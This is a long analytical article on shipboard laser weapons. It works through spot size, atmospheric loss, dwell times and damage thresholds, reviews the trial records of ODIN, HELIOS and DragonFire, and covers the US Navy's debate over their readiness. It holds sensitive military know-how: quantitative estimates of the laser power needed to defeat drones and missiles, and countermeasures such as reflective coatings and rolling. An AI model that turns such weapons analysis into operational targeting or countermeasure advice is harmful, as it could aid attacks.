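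Real spots are several times larger. The laser produces an imperfect beam, which Emir allows for by tripling the ideal spread. Vibration and tracking errors make the spot wander, an effect called jitter. Turbulence bends different parts of the beam in different directions. The model combines these effects by adding the squares of their contributions to the spot's radius:

total² = beam spread² + jitter² + turbulence²

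The jitter term is the angular error multiplied by the range. The turbulence term is *λR* / (π*r*₀), where *r*₀, the Fried parameter, is the width over which light waves stay roughly in step after passing through the air. With 5 microradians of jitter and moderate turbulence, the three terms are about 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2 centimeters at 3 kilometers, which makes the spot nearly 6 centimeters across.

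The air also absorbs some of the light and scatters some of it out of the beam. The fraction that reaches the target is:

transmission = exp(−*αR*)

The extinction coefficient *α* measures how quickly the beam weakens with distance. Dividing the power that arrives by the area of the spot gives the intensity *I*, and the dwell time *t* follows from it:

*I* = *P* × exp(−*αR*) / (π*d*² / 4)

*t* = *F* / *I*

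*P* is the power of the beam as it leaves the ship, *d* is the actual diameter of the spot, and *F* is the energy needed per unit area to cause the damage.

*F* is the hardest of these quantities to establish. In the US National Defense University textbook *Effects of Directed Energy Weapons*, Nielsen (1994) uses 10 kilojoules per square centimeter as a general threshold, because that is roughly enough to vaporize a hole 1 centimeter deep in most solids. For thinner targets, Nielsen suggests reducing the figure in proportion, which gives 2 kilojoules per square centimeter for a 2-millimeter skin.

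The following illustrative example assumes a 60-kilowatt beam, a target that stays 3 kilometers away, a 10-centimeter spot and an *α* of 0.1 per kilometer. It ignores heating of the air and doesn't describe any particular weapon.

- The transmission is exp(−0.3), or 0.74, so about 44 kilowatts reach the target.
- The spot covers 78.5 square centimeters, so the intensity is about 570 watts per square centimeter.
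- Delivering 2 kilojoules per square centimeter takes about 3.5 seconds.
- Delivering 10 kilojoules per square centimeter takes about 18 seconds.

The dwell times depend strongly on the size of the spot. If the beam formed the 6-centimeter spot of Emir's model instead, the intensity would almost triple and the dwell times would fall to about 1.3 and 6.4 seconds. Getting the same improvement from power alone would take a laser of about 167 kilowatts. Steady pointing and good optics therefore matter a great deal, and a laser's advertised power is a poor guide to its effect unless the spot size is also known.

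### How much energy a target can take

A laser also has to deliver its energy quickly, because the target loses some of the heat to the surrounding metal and the air rushing past. Nielsen points out that the sun delivers about 5 kilojoules to each square centimeter of the ground in a day, half the general damage threshold, without melting parked cars. The cars lose the heat as fast as they gain it.

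*Lethality Effects of a High-Power Solid-State Laser* (Boley, Fochs and Rubenchik, 2007) describes experiments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which researchers fired a 25-kilowatt laser at aluminum plates 1 centimeter thick while air blew across them at about 100 meters per second.

| Plate | Intensity | Result | Energy delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted dull gray | about 2.8 kW/cm² | melted through in just over 2 seconds | about 6 kJ/cm² |
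| Bare | about 3.2 kW/cm² | no melting in 5 seconds | about 16 kJ/cm² |
| Bare | about 6.2 kW/cm² | melted through in about 3 seconds | about 19 kJ/cm² |

Each energy in the last column is the intensity multiplied by the time. Paint made the largest difference because it absorbs far more light than bare aluminum, which reflects most of it. In the slower test of bare metal, heat also spread sideways quickly enough to keep the plate below its melting point. Boley and colleagues found that iron melted through in a stream of air but not in a stream of nitrogen. The hot iron burned in the air, which they estimated added about 35 percent to the energy it received.

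These results suggest that Nielsen's 10 kilojoules is a reasonable figure for 1 centimeter of aluminum, though it is too high for the painted plate and too low for the bare ones. They also suggest that the 18 seconds in the example is too short for thick bare metal. The beam in the example is less than a fifth as intense as the one that did not melt the plate in 5 seconds, so the heat has even more time to escape.

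The example holds up better for thin metal. Emir calculates that melting 1 millimeter of aluminum in 3 seconds takes about 113 watts per square centimeter, but this appears to count only the power that the metal absorbs. Emir puts the absorbed share at about a fifth, so the beam would have to deliver roughly 570 watts per square centimeter, almost exactly the intensity in the example. Mobility Engineering's *Counter-Directed Energy Weapons* gives a longer time as a rule of thumb, five to ten seconds to destroy each target.

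### Why missiles call for more power than drones

O'Rourke (2015), in *Navy Shipboard Lasers for Surface, Air, and Missile Defense*, compared government and industry estimates of the power needed against different targets. The estimates varied but fell into rough classes. The table lists these classes with the intensities and dwell times for the same 3-kilometer example.

| Beam power | Intensity | Time for 2 kJ/cm² | Time for 10 kJ/cm² | Targets in O'Rourke's classes |
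|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 94 W/cm² | 21 s | 106 s | Some drones at short range, especially fragile ones |
| 60 kW | 570 W/cm² | 3.5 s | 18 s | More drones and some small boats |
| 100 kW | 940 W/cm² | 2.1 s | 11 s | Also some rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds |
| 300 kW | 2,800 W/cm² | 0.7 s | 3.5 s | Also crewed aircraft and some missiles |
| 1,000 kW | 9,400 W/cm² | 0.2 s | 1.1 s | Also supersonic anti-ship missiles and ballistic missiles |

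A 60-kilowatt laser can damage a thin skin in a few seconds. Many drones are slow, so a crew usually has that much time, and light materials fail sooner. In Physics Today's example of a 300-kilowatt laser, a target with a plastic shell fails in less than a second and one with a centimeter of aluminum in about 2.5 seconds. Tests also support using moderate power against small drones. O'Rourke reports that a 33-kilowatt Navy prototype succeeded against all 12 drones it engaged in three series of tests between 2009 and 2012. Those in the 2010 tests were propeller-driven and flew at 100 knots or less. More powerful lasers can also defeat larger aircraft. Laser Wars' *How to Counter a Laser Weapon* describes an assessment in which a few seconds of a 100-kilowatt beam destroyed three of four drone types, while the fourth survived because of its distance.

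A cruise missile leaves the laser less time and may require more energy. Naval Gazing's *Lasers at Sea Part 2* puts the Harpoon, a fairly slow anti-ship missile, at about 240 meters per second. At that speed it would cover the 3 kilometers in 12.5 seconds, less than the 18 seconds the 60-kilowatt laser needs to reach the higher threshold.

This comparison slightly understates the laser's effect, because the spot shrinks and the air absorbs less as the missile approaches. Suppose the laser starts firing when the missile is 3 kilometers away, and the spot shrinks in proportion to the range. The 60-kilowatt laser would then deliver 10 kilojoules per square centimeter by the time the Harpoon was about 1.3 kilometers away, and the 300-kilowatt laser by about 2.4 kilometers. Against a missile at twice the speed of sound, the distances fall to about 0.7 and 1.7 kilometers. These are best cases,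 since they again leave out how the beam heats the air and how heat escapes from the target.

The distance matters because, as Naval Gazing notes, debris from a target destroyed close to the ship can be a problem for lasers as well as guns. The danger is much smaller with a drone flying at 50 meters per second, but a drone carrying a large explosive charge is still better destroyed farther away.

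For these reasons, 300 kilowatts has become a common reference point for missile defense. In an email quoted in the article on CSBA's site, Gunzinger wrote that some consider it an important threshold against some types of cruise missile, assuming a head-on shot. Lloyd also spoke of the Navy's "glide slope for 300 kilowatts." The Congressional Research Service writes that the 300- or 600-kilowatt lasers the Navy wants for a proposed class of battleship could counter at least some anti-ship cruise missiles, especially at 600 kilowatts. None of these statements sets a firm threshold. In the White Sands test, a laser brought down a target representing a subsonic cruise missile, but one success does not show how the weapon would perform in other weather or against a missile heading for it.

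Other countries' programs also distinguish between drones and missiles. European Security & Defence's *Ground based DEWs from science fiction to operational deployment* (2025) lists drones, rockets, artillery and mortars among the near-term targets for directed-energy weapons, and cruise missiles among the later ones. In 2025, China displayed a 30-kilowatt truck-mounted laser for use against drones and a separate naval laser, the LY-1, which ASPI's *Light speed weapons* (2026) describes as optimized for defending ships against incoming missiles.

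### Weather and turbulence

A laser needs a clear line of sight to its target. Like radar, it cannot reach a sea-skimming missile still below the horizon, and waves can briefly hide a small boat. Light that misses the target keeps going and can endanger eyes, aircraft and satellites.

Rain and fog can stop a laser from working at all. If thick haze raised *α* in the example from 0.1 to 1 per kilometer, only 5 percent of the light would arrive. The intensity would drop to 38 watts per square centimeter, and delivering 2 kilojoules per square centimeter would take 52 seconds, long enough for much of the heat to leak away. Adding power is a poor remedy because restoring the original intensity would take about 900 kilowatts. In clear but humid air, designers can reduce absorption by choosing a wavelength that water vapor absorbs weakly. O'Rourke lists several, including one at 1.045 micrometers,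 close to the wavelength in Emir's model. This helps little in fog, whose droplets scatter light across a wide range of wavelengths.

Turbulence weakens the beam even on a clear day. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts, which is also why distant objects shimmer in the heat. In simulations that Emir reproduces for a 5-kilometer path, strong turbulence reduced the peak intensity to less than a tenth of its value in very calm air. The effect tends to be strongest around noon on sunny days and weakest shortly before sunrise and after sunset.

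Adaptive optics can correct part of this distortion. A sensor measures how the air distorts the light, and a flexible mirror changes shape many times a second to distort the outgoing beam the opposite way. The correction makes the spot smaller but cannot restore light that the air absorbs or scatters.

### The problem of the head-on shot

The light that the air absorbs causes a second problem, thermal blooming. The beam warms the air along its path, and the warm air acts like a lens that spreads the beam. Wind across the beam reduces the effect by carrying the warm air away. A breeze of 3 meters per second replaces the air in a 30-centimeter beam in a tenth of a second.

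Emir measures blooming with a distortion number, which rises with the laser's power and the amount of light the air absorbs, and falls as the beam widens or the crosswind strengthens. Blooming becomes significant above about 25. For a 100-kilowatt laser at 5 kilometers, the number is 465 in a crosswind of 3 meters per second and 279 at 5 meters per second. At 60 kilowatts and 3 kilometers, with the same beam and air, the number in the weaker wind would still be around 170, so the dwell times in the example are probably too short for a light wind.

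Blooming also limits the useful power of a laser. Above a critical level that depends on the air and the wind, extra power heats the air along the beam so much that the intensity on the target falls. The fivefold gain from 60 to 300 kilowatts in the table is therefore an upper limit.

The target's direction is just as important. The beam sweeps into fresh air as it follows a drone crossing in front of the ship, but it hardly moves when a missile flies straight at the ship, so it keeps heating the same air. In Emir's simulation of a 200-kilowatt laser, raising the target's speed from 10 to 55 meters per second increased the intensity on the target in every direction except along the line on which the wind, ship and target were all moving, where there was no crosswind and the extra speed made no difference. Using a model of sea air, Penano, Sprangle and Hafizi also found in *Propagation of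 High Energy Laser Beams Through Atmospheric Stagnation Zones* that pockets of air with no effective crosswind can greatly worsen blooming.

A weapon aimed at the ship will usually approach on a nearly constant bearing, so a laser used in self-defense usually has to fire head-on, which is its hardest shot. A crosswind can help, whether it comes from natural wind or from the ship moving across the line of fire. The Congressional Research Service suggests that interceptor missiles or a gun such as Phalanx might suit head-on targets better.

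It also notes that most laser tests have used crossing targets. O'Rourke wrote the same in 2015, so the sentence may have been carried over from an earlier edition. If it is still accurate, a decade of testing has included relatively few targets flying straight at the ship, the most important case for ship defense. A high success rate against crossing drones is good evidence of how a laser would perform against surveillance drones and attacks on neighboring ships, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against a missile coming straight in.

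An attacker can further lengthen the dwell by changing the missile's surface or making it roll in flight. A reflective surface absorbs less light, as the bare aluminum at Livermore showed, and a layer designed to burn away can carry off heat. Rolling spreads the heat around the missile's body. These measures may add weight or cost to the missile. At very high intensities, vapor from the target can also absorb part of the beam. A longer dwell also delays the ship's defense against other targets, because a laser can heat only one target at a time and needs several more seconds to move to the next.

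## What ODIN, HELIOS and DragonFire have done

The US Navy has two kinds of laser on its destroyers. ODIN dazzles sensors, and HELIOS can also burn through a drone. Britain is preparing its own laser, DragonFire, for its Type 45 destroyers. HELIOS and DragonFire have both shot down drones in trials, but neither is publicly reported to have stopped an anti-ship missile, the threat that Phalanx and the Rolling Airframe Missile are designed to counter. Only ODIN has been installed on more than one ship.

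### The first lasers at sea

In August 2014 the US Navy mounted the Laser Weapon System (LaWS), reportedly a 30-kilowatt laser, on USS *Ponce*, a converted amphibious ship that served as a floating base in the Persian Gulf. LaWS was the prototype from the drone tests of 2009 to 2012, and the Navy wanted to evaluate it in operational use against swarms of small boats and drones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy declared the laser operational that December. It stayed aboard until *Ponce* left service in October 2017. The Navy then removed it and planned to refurbish it for land tests in support of HELIOS rather than move it to another ship.

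In October 2015 Northrop Grumman won a competition to build the next, more ambitious demonstrator, a laser of up to 150 kilowatts. The Navy installed it on the amphibious ship USS *Portland* in autumn 2019. On 16 May 2020 the laser disabled a small drone over the Pacific, and in late 2021 it hit a stationary target on the water in the Gulf of Aden, according to *Navy HELIOS Laser Aboard USS Preble Zaps Drone In Latest Test*, from TWZ (The War Zone). Both were modest targets for a laser that powerful. The Navy scheduled its removal to begin in early 2023.

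Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, had commanded a destroyer squadron in Bahrain while *Ponce* was in the Gulf. In early 2024 he complained to reporters that ten years had passed and "we still don't have something we can field." Several destroyers already carried dazzlers, so McLane presumably meant a laser that could destroy its target.

| System | Power class | Intended effect | Connection to the ship | Location in 2026 |
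|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Not public | Dazzles sensors | Stand-alone | Seven US destroyers; an eighth unit ashore for training |
| HELIOS | 60 kW | Dazzles sensors; destroys drones; damages small boats | Part of the Aegis combat system | USS *Preble* |
| DragonFire | 50 kW (demonstrator) | Destroys drones | Planned link to the ship's combat system | British test ranges; first destroyer due in 2027 |

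### ODIN

ODIN is short for Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy. By early 2017 US Pacific Command had made an urgent request for a way to counter surveillance drones, and the Navy gave the work to its own engineers at Dahlgren, Virginia. They took two and a half years to go from an approved idea to a unit on the destroyer USS *Dewey* in 2019. Rear Admiral Seiko Okano said in 2021 that the Navy could move quickly because the government had designed, built, tested and installed the system itself. It probably also helped that ODIN bolts on and works by itself, so the Navy did not have to build it into Aegis first.

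The Navy paid for eight units and fitted them to eight Flight IIA *Arleigh Burke* destroyers. Trevithick (2026), in *Containerized Variant Of Navy’s Drone-Swatting HELIOS Laser Being Pushed By Congress*, reports that seven were still in place in May 2026. The Navy had temporarily removed the eighth from USS *Kidd*, which was completing two years of maintenance, and was using it to train sailors at Port Hueneme, California.

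The Navy's budget papers describe ODIN as a way to dazzle drones and other platforms that gather intelligence. A Navy spokesman, Captain Danny Hernandez, said in 2020 that the effect was temporary, but did not give the laser's power. Dazzling a surveillance drone protects the ship indirectly, because an attacker who cannot see the ship has more trouble aiming missiles at it. Trevithick also describes a use that is point defense in the strict sense, blinding the optical or infrared seeker of an incoming weapon so that it flies off course.

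Outsiders cannot easily judge how well ODIN does either job. Okano said the eight ships would test the whole sequence, from a sailor first detecting a drone to the drone becoming useless, but the Navy appears to have released less about those tests than about the few HELIOS firings.

The Navy doesn't intend to put ODIN in its present form on the rest of the fleet. Okano said the Navy wanted the capability on many ships but would transfer it to HELIOS after the eight ships had tested it. The budget is consistent with that plan, because by fiscal 2025 the Navy had moved ODIN from its research account to procurement and maintenance accounts, which pay to sustain the eight units it already has.

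### HELIOS

HELIOS stands for high-energy laser with integrated optical dazzler and surveillance. Lockheed Martin builds it with a 60-kilowatt-class laser and has talked of raising the power to 150 kilowatts. The same mount can watch a target, dazzle it or, at full power, burn it. In early 2018 the Navy signed a $150 million contract for two systems, one for a destroyer and one for tests on land, with options for up to nine production units. Congress then barred the Navy from buying more than one per fiscal year until it had submitted a detailed acquisition plan. Only one ship has received the weapon.

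HELIOS reached the Wallops Island test site in December 2020. In a test there in October 2021, it took over the track of a fast target from Aegis. The handover was the most important result, because HELIOS depends on that link, which ODIN does not have. Tyler Griffin, a Lockheed director, told Janes that the laser then "engaged" the target, a weaker claim than saying it destroyed the target. Griffin described the result as a sign of basic capability against more difficult threats, and named drones and small boats as the targets for a 60-kilowatt beam.

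Another Lockheed executive, Joe Ottaviano, had gone further in January 2021, saying that HELIOS at high power could put a hole through drones, low-flying aircraft and, in some cases, missiles. At 60 kilowatts, the beam must stay on its target for a long time, which leaves little margin against a fast or thick-skinned missile. A few months later, Okano said it was unclear whether HELIOS would defend against cruise missiles or serve as a step toward a laser that could.

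The Navy installed HELIOS on *Preble* in 2022. It sits in front of the bridge, on the pedestal where earlier ships of the class carry a Phalanx. Flight IIA destroyers such as *Preble* have only one Phalanx, above the hangar at the other end of the ship, so the laser supplements the gun. In 2021 Rich Calabrese of Lockheed told TWZ that engineers in New Jersey had fired a laser under the control of the Aegis software. He said the company was building in the ability to coordinate lasers with other weapons automatically.

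*Preble* shot down a target drone with HELIOS in fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. The Pentagon's operational test office disclosed the shot in its next annual report and said the test was meant to check the system's function and performance. The office did not give the location, date, distance or type of drone. The ship moved its home port from San Diego to Japan late that September.

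Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors in early 2026 that HELIOS had "neutralized four drone threats" in a later, larger demonstration that the Navy ran at sea. He gave no date. TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing* reports that Lockheed, when asked for details, pointed to a January 2026 speech in which McLane said *Preble* had carried out successful laser tests at sea "last fall," so the demonstration took place in fall 2025. The Navy has confirmed the season and the success, but the figure of four drones comes from Lockheed.

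In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Navy planned to end HELIOS testing and fleet support in September 2025. The demonstration took place in the last days of the planned testing or after it, which suggests that the Navy wanted to keep using the weapon beyond its original trial period.

Four drones are better evidence than one, because a ship is likely to face several at once. But TWZ points out that nobody has said how long the laser took to disable each drone, how quickly it moved to the next, how near the drones were or how they were flying. Taiclet's description doesn't specify whether they arrived together or one at a time, minutes apart. Arriving together would have tested whether a laser can keep up with a saturation attack, an attack by more weapons than the defense can engage in the time available, while separate arrivals would have tested reliability. It is also unclear from the description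 whether all four drones crashed, because the Navy and Lockheed use "neutralize" and "defeat" for a range of effects, and HELIOS can blind a drone as well as burn it.

HELIOS remains a single experimental weapon. Trevithick reports that the Navy, in its latest budget request, calls it a research and development asset and not a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an approved acquisition program with its own long-term funding. HELIOS has gone to sea, but the Navy has not committed to buying more. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed $5 million for a version in a shipping container. The same draft bill would have cut $5 million from the Navy's budget line for directed energy because the committee considered the line's growth unjustified.

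It is unclear whether HELIOS has fired in combat during the 2026 war with Iran. Trevithick, writing after the war had begun, describes only tests and calls the weapon largely experimental. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, reported no combat use in the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #10* (2026), his 2 September message to the fleet, although he was arguing that lasers are ready for service and a combat success would have been his best evidence. Claims that HELIOS has shot down Iranian drones or missiles remain unproven unless the Navy confirms them.

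### DragonFire

MBDA, Leonardo and QinetiQ developed DragonFire with the British defense ministry's research laboratory. The program began in 2017, and the UK Ministry of Defence and the companies together invested £100 million in the demonstrator. Scott, in *MBDA to deliver DragonFire LDEW for RN Type 45 destroyers*, puts it in the 50-kilowatt class and says it fills a 40-foot shipping container.

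The demonstrator uses coherent beam combining, which merges several laser beams so that their waves stay in step. Scott reports that this produces a better beam and more accurate aim than combining beams without matching their waves. DragonFire may therefore form a smaller spot and do more damage per kilowatt than a laser with a poorer beam. The ministry has not published the spot size, so outsiders cannot compare DragonFire with HELIOS on this point.

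DragonFire's designers took on the difficulties one at a time. According to Naval News' *UK Contracts for DragonFire Naval Laser Capability*, a first trial in 2021 used a low-power beam to test whether the system could follow a target and hold an aimpoint. High-power firings followed in 2022, including shots below the horizon, and the team first fired above the horizon in 2023. Such shots carry more risk to aircraft and satellites, because neither the ground nor the sea stops a beam that misses. A ship's laser must be able to fire upward, because many drones approach from above.

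In spring 2025 the team ran a much longer trial against small drones. Naval Technology reports that the laser fired more than 300 shots and shot down 30 drones, with some high-power firing in rain. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the shots were for improving tracking and targeting, and the ministry did not say how many were attempts to destroy a drone. The trial is mainly useful as evidence of reliability, since the laser fired so many times in a few weeks. The firing in rain is also useful evidence, but how useful depends on how heavy the rain was and how far away the targets were.

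Accounts differ on where this trial happened. Scott places it at the ministry's range in the Hebrides, off the west coast of Scotland, between March and May, but Naval News places trials against small drones earlier that year at Porton Down, an inland research site in southern England. The location matters a little because damp sea air weakens a beam more than dry air does.

The sources agree that DragonFire's October 2025 trial took place in the Hebrides. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones* says the target drones could fly at up to 650 kilometers an hour and calls the result a British first. DragonFire had already fired above the horizon, so the new achievement was tracking, targeting and shooting down fast drones there.

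At 650 kilometers an hour, or about 180 meters per second, a drone flies at three-quarters of the speed of a Harpoon missile and would cover 3 kilometers in about 17 seconds. In the earlier worked example, a 50-kilowatt beam at that distance would need about 4 seconds to deliver 2 kilojoules per square centimeter, enough to defeat a thin skin, and about 21 seconds to deliver 10 kilojoules. A 50-kilowatt laser could plausibly bring down a light drone at that speed with time to spare, but a sturdier missile might reach the ship first. The ministry gave the drones' top speed but did not say how fast they were flying when DragonFire hit them, how many there were, or whether any flew straight at the laser.

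The ministry also says that DragonFire can hit a £1 coin a kilometer away. The coin is about 23 millimeters across, so the beam has to stay within roughly 12 microradians of its center. That is good aim, but at 3 kilometers the same error would move the beam 3.5 centimeters off its aimpoint, enough to spread the heat noticeably and make the laser take longer to do damage.

On 20 November 2025 the ministry awarded MBDA a £316 million contract for what it calls a minimum deployable capability, a first version that is good enough to use and can be improved later. Naval News reports that the contract covers two Type 45 destroyers and that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, confirmed a commitment to two more. The engineers have to shrink the system from a 40-foot container to a 20-foot one, toughen it for use at sea and connect it to the ship's combat system. They also plan more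 automation so that one operator can control it. The demonstrator has so far fired on land test ranges, and DragonFire still has to show that it can do the same from a moving ship.

Type 45 destroyers already carry Sea Viper missiles, 30-millimeter guns and Phalanx (Royal Navy, 2025). Pollard told reporters that DragonFire complements missiles rather than replacing them. The laser will add a layer of defense between the long-range missiles and the close-in guns, mainly against drones.

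#### The 2027 date

In April 2024 the Royal Navy brought DragonFire's planned deployment forward from 2032 to 2027, Janes reported. Statements about how many ships will have the laser in 2027 differ. *Warships* (Eagle, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, committed the government to equipping four destroyers "starting in 2027," but a few months later Naval Technology wrote that all six Type 45s would have it by 2027. After the contract, *Type 45 Destroyers* (Pollard, 2025) promised only that the first unit would arrive in 2027.

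In March 2026 Pollard was still saying that the ministry was "on track" to install DragonFire on a Type 45 in 2027, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms plan to put laser weapons on warships*. He had been asked when the trials would end. In *HMS Dragon*, Pollard (2026) gave no end date and said that the program aimed to deliver a basic weapon early and then develop it.

On 20 July a member of Parliament asked Pollard for the date of installation. Pollard replied that the government would invest £490 million in directed-energy weapons and was exploring uses for DragonFire in a range of environments, with lessons from the recent conflict in the Middle East. Naval Technology found it odd that the reply did not mention 2027, because the government's own Defence Investment Plan says Type 45s will receive DragonFire "from 2027," and QinetiQ repeated the year in a release on the same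 day. In another written answer, reported by the UK Defence Journal, Pollard said the £490 million, spread over four years, "will deliver DragonFire," but again gave no date. The journal describes the aim more loosely, as a laser aboard a ship before the end of the decade.

More recent reports still give 2027, the original year, for the first planned installation. Janes listed that date in July, and *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026) gave the same year in November and reported that the government was also considering DragonFire for use on land.

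So 2027 is still the official plan, and the July answer is weak evidence of a delay. A minister may avoid giving a date because it has slipped, because it is under review, or because the civil servant who drafted the reply was making a different point. The contract is a better reason for caution, because it runs for 29 months, to about April 2028, and the first ship is due by the end of 2027. That leaves only a few months for the second ship and any late problems. Because the plan says "from 2027", the government could also keep its word with one ship in December of that year and the rest much later.

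### Lasers for cruise missiles and lasers in containers

The US Navy's best public evidence that a laser can stop a cruise missile still comes from the February 2022 test against a surrogate at White Sands. The prototype, Lockheed's Layered Laser Defense, also tracked or shot down other targets during those tests, including small quadcopters and fixed-wing drones. In March 2020 the Navy had given Lockheed $22.4 million to put the weapon on a Littoral Combat Ship, with the work due to finish by July 2021. According to press reports, the ship was USS *Little Rock* and the laser's power was 150 kilowatts. In 2022 the Navy had no plan to field the prototype, and in early 2023 Lockheed was still developing a version for the ship.

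A separate Navy program, HELCAP, is meant to counter anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy writes in its fiscal 2026 budget that the program has produced a laser source powerful enough to defeat them. A weapon also needs a telescope, a tracking system, cooling and a place on a ship. Next, the Navy will fire prototype weapons at stand-ins for cruise missiles in a series of trials under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has also paid three companies a total of $178 million to build 300-kilowatt-class laser sources, each using a different method.

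The Navy's plans for such lasers have changed more than once. A Navy chart from August 2022 showed two successors to HELIOS, followed by a laser defense against cruise missiles. None of these appeared on the May 2024 version, and the Congressional Research Service asks whether the Navy had dropped them. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced a class of battleships that would each carry two lasers of 300 or 600 kilowatts. Caudle said a month later that a megawatt laser would not be excessive for such a ship. Accounts of when the Navy would buy the first battleship range from 2028 to the early 2030s, so these lasers are at least several years from going to sea.

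Smaller lasers may reach ships sooner because they fit in containers or on pallets. In April 2026 the Navy disclosed a test of LOCUST, AeroVironment's counter-drone laser, on the deck of the aircraft carrier USS *George H.W. Bush*. AeroVironment had already developed a pallet-mounted version for the Army. For the carrier, it protected the electronics against salt fog, damp and vibration and added equipment to compensate for the ship's motion. The test suggests the Navy could put a laser on a ship for one deployment without a long stay in a shipyard.

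For fiscal 2027, the Navy requested $75.6 million for a more powerful weapon, the Joint Laser Weapon System, which would begin with a containerized 150-kilowatt-class laser and lead to 300- and 500-kilowatt designs. Trevithick sees a containerized HELIOS as a possible step toward that weapon, but doubts that a container would be as tough as the installation on *Preble* and asks how it would connect to a ship's combat system. Without that connection, the laser would have to find its own targets or wait for sailors to pass them on, and the Navy would lose much of what it gained at Wallops Island.

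### The argument over readiness

In his September directive, Caudle wrote that the question "is no longer whether these systems work" but how quickly the Navy can field them. He called for containerized lasers on several classes of ship and said that sailors operating the weapons at sea would improve them faster than testing alone. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) places the directive in the context of the Iran war, in which US forces had used up a significant part of their interceptors.

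Seventeen months earlier, in April 2025, Admiral James Kilby, then acting as the Navy's top officer, had taken a different view. By then *Preble* had been testing HELIOS for more than a year. Kilby told reporters that "I'm not ready to go all in yet on buying these things" and that he first needed to be relatively sure of the result in action. He also saw no pressing need to deploy lasers.

The two admirals were applying different tests. Caudle is right if a laser "works" when it can destroy a drone. LaWS did that more than a decade ago, and HELIOS and DragonFire have done it since. Kilby wanted to know how often the weapon would succeed in a real fight, which the public record doesn't yet show. For HELIOS, the record covers at most five drones, under undisclosed conditions. DragonFire has a larger total, but nobody has published its failures. Neither record includes a missile flying straight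 at the ship.

Caudle had earlier held a view close to Kilby's. In January 2025, as head of US Fleet Forces Command, he said that the Navy should be embarrassed by its slow progress and that lasers were not yet an acceptable way to "take out missile systems." The four-drone demonstration and the LOCUST test came between that speech and his directive, but neither involved a missile. The Navy's need for lasers seems to have changed more than the evidence that they can stop missiles. Fighting in the Red Sea and then against Iran had shown how fast cheap drones can use up expensive interceptors, and a laser that handles only drones would still save those interceptors for other targets.

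His September claims are also narrower than some of his earlier ones. In January 2026 he said that "point defense needs to shift to directed energy" and that a laser should be a ship's first choice against anything in its line of sight. The directive describes lasers as an addition to missiles and guns. It lists most drones, small boats and "selected cruise missile threats" among the suitable targets for current and emerging systems. The tests support the claim about drones, but the claim about cruise missiles rests mainly on the one surrogate at White Sands and on weapons the Navy has yet to build.

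The Navy has been reluctant to buy lasers partly because of their cost. In 2021 it estimated that a 60-kilowatt laser, built in limited numbers, would cost about $100 million per ship. At that price, equipping all 73 of its *Arleigh Burke* destroyers would cost about $7.3 billion. David Kiel, who directed the laser office at the Office of Naval Research, said in 2023 that fielding the first true program of record would take about a billion dollars, and that this was why the Navy had experimented so much. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then director of surface warfare, put part of the blame on optimism, telling a naval conference in January 2024 that the Navy and its suppliers sometimes "over promise and under deliver" on lasers.

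The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found another obstacle in 2023. The Navy had identified a possible office to take over its laser prototypes but had no written agreements to transfer them. The auditors warned that without such agreements, the Navy might develop weapons that do not fit the fleet's needs. The Navy has installed HELIOS on a warship and used it successfully, but has no approved program to turn it into a standard weapon.

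Ships also have limited electricity to spare, especially the newest Flight III destroyers, whose large radar uses most of the generating capacity. Rear Admiral Ron Boxall said in 2019 that to fit HELIOS on a Flight III, the Navy would have to take something off the ship or manage its power very aggressively. *Preble* is an older Flight IIA, so its success does not show that the latest ships could carry the same weapon. Keller (2026), in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet*, reads Caudle's May 2026 testimony to Congress as an admission of this limit, because Caudle tied the most powerful lasers to future ships designed with enough power and cooling.

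Keller concludes that a true laser fleet cannot begin until the first battleship or next-generation frigate leaves the shipyard. That is probably right for lasers meant to stop cruise missiles, but too pessimistic for those meant to stop drones. LOCUST has already operated from a carrier deck, and a containerized laser of moderate power could go on any ship with enough deck space and electricity. Caudle's call for speed is most realistic for these smaller weapons.

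Britain is already doing what Caudle recommends. It has ordered a laser for specified types of target, accepted that the first version will be basic and set a date for it to go to sea. If DragonFire meets that date, the Royal Navy will learn within a year or two how often the weapon is available, how much weather limits it and whether crews trust it. Bad-weather patrols on a Type 45 would provide some of the evidence that Kilby wanted before spending the money.

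## How much time each weapon leaves for a decision

The decision window is the time between a firm track on a target and the last moment at which firing still stops it at the distance the crew has chosen. Its length depends mainly on when the ship first sees the target, how fast the target flies and how far away the crew wants to stop it. A firing trial can show whether a weapon hits, but not how long the window would have been. Public figures allow a rough estimate for each weapon, and the estimates differ more than the weapons' speeds would suggest.

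### When a sea-skimmer comes into view

The window for a sea-skimming missile cannot open before the missile rises above the ship's radar horizon. By Pythagoras's theorem, an antenna *h* meters above the sea has a straight line of sight to a horizon about 3.57√*h* kilometers away. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, so they reach about 15 percent farther, and the missile's own height adds a second term of the same kind. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the combined formula:

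*d* = 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometers, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in meters. For an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, *d* is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 kilometers.

A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 meters per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds. If the missile flies at 2 meters instead of 5, the horizon shrinks to 24.3 kilometers, and the ship loses 11 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 4 against the faster one. Raising the antenna to 30 meters would restore slightly more time than that.

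### The window for a gun and for a missile

Suppose that the ship has a firm track the moment the missile crosses the horizon, that the missile flies straight at the ship at constant speed, and that the weapon fires as soon as someone gives the order. The window is then:

window = (*d* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *u*

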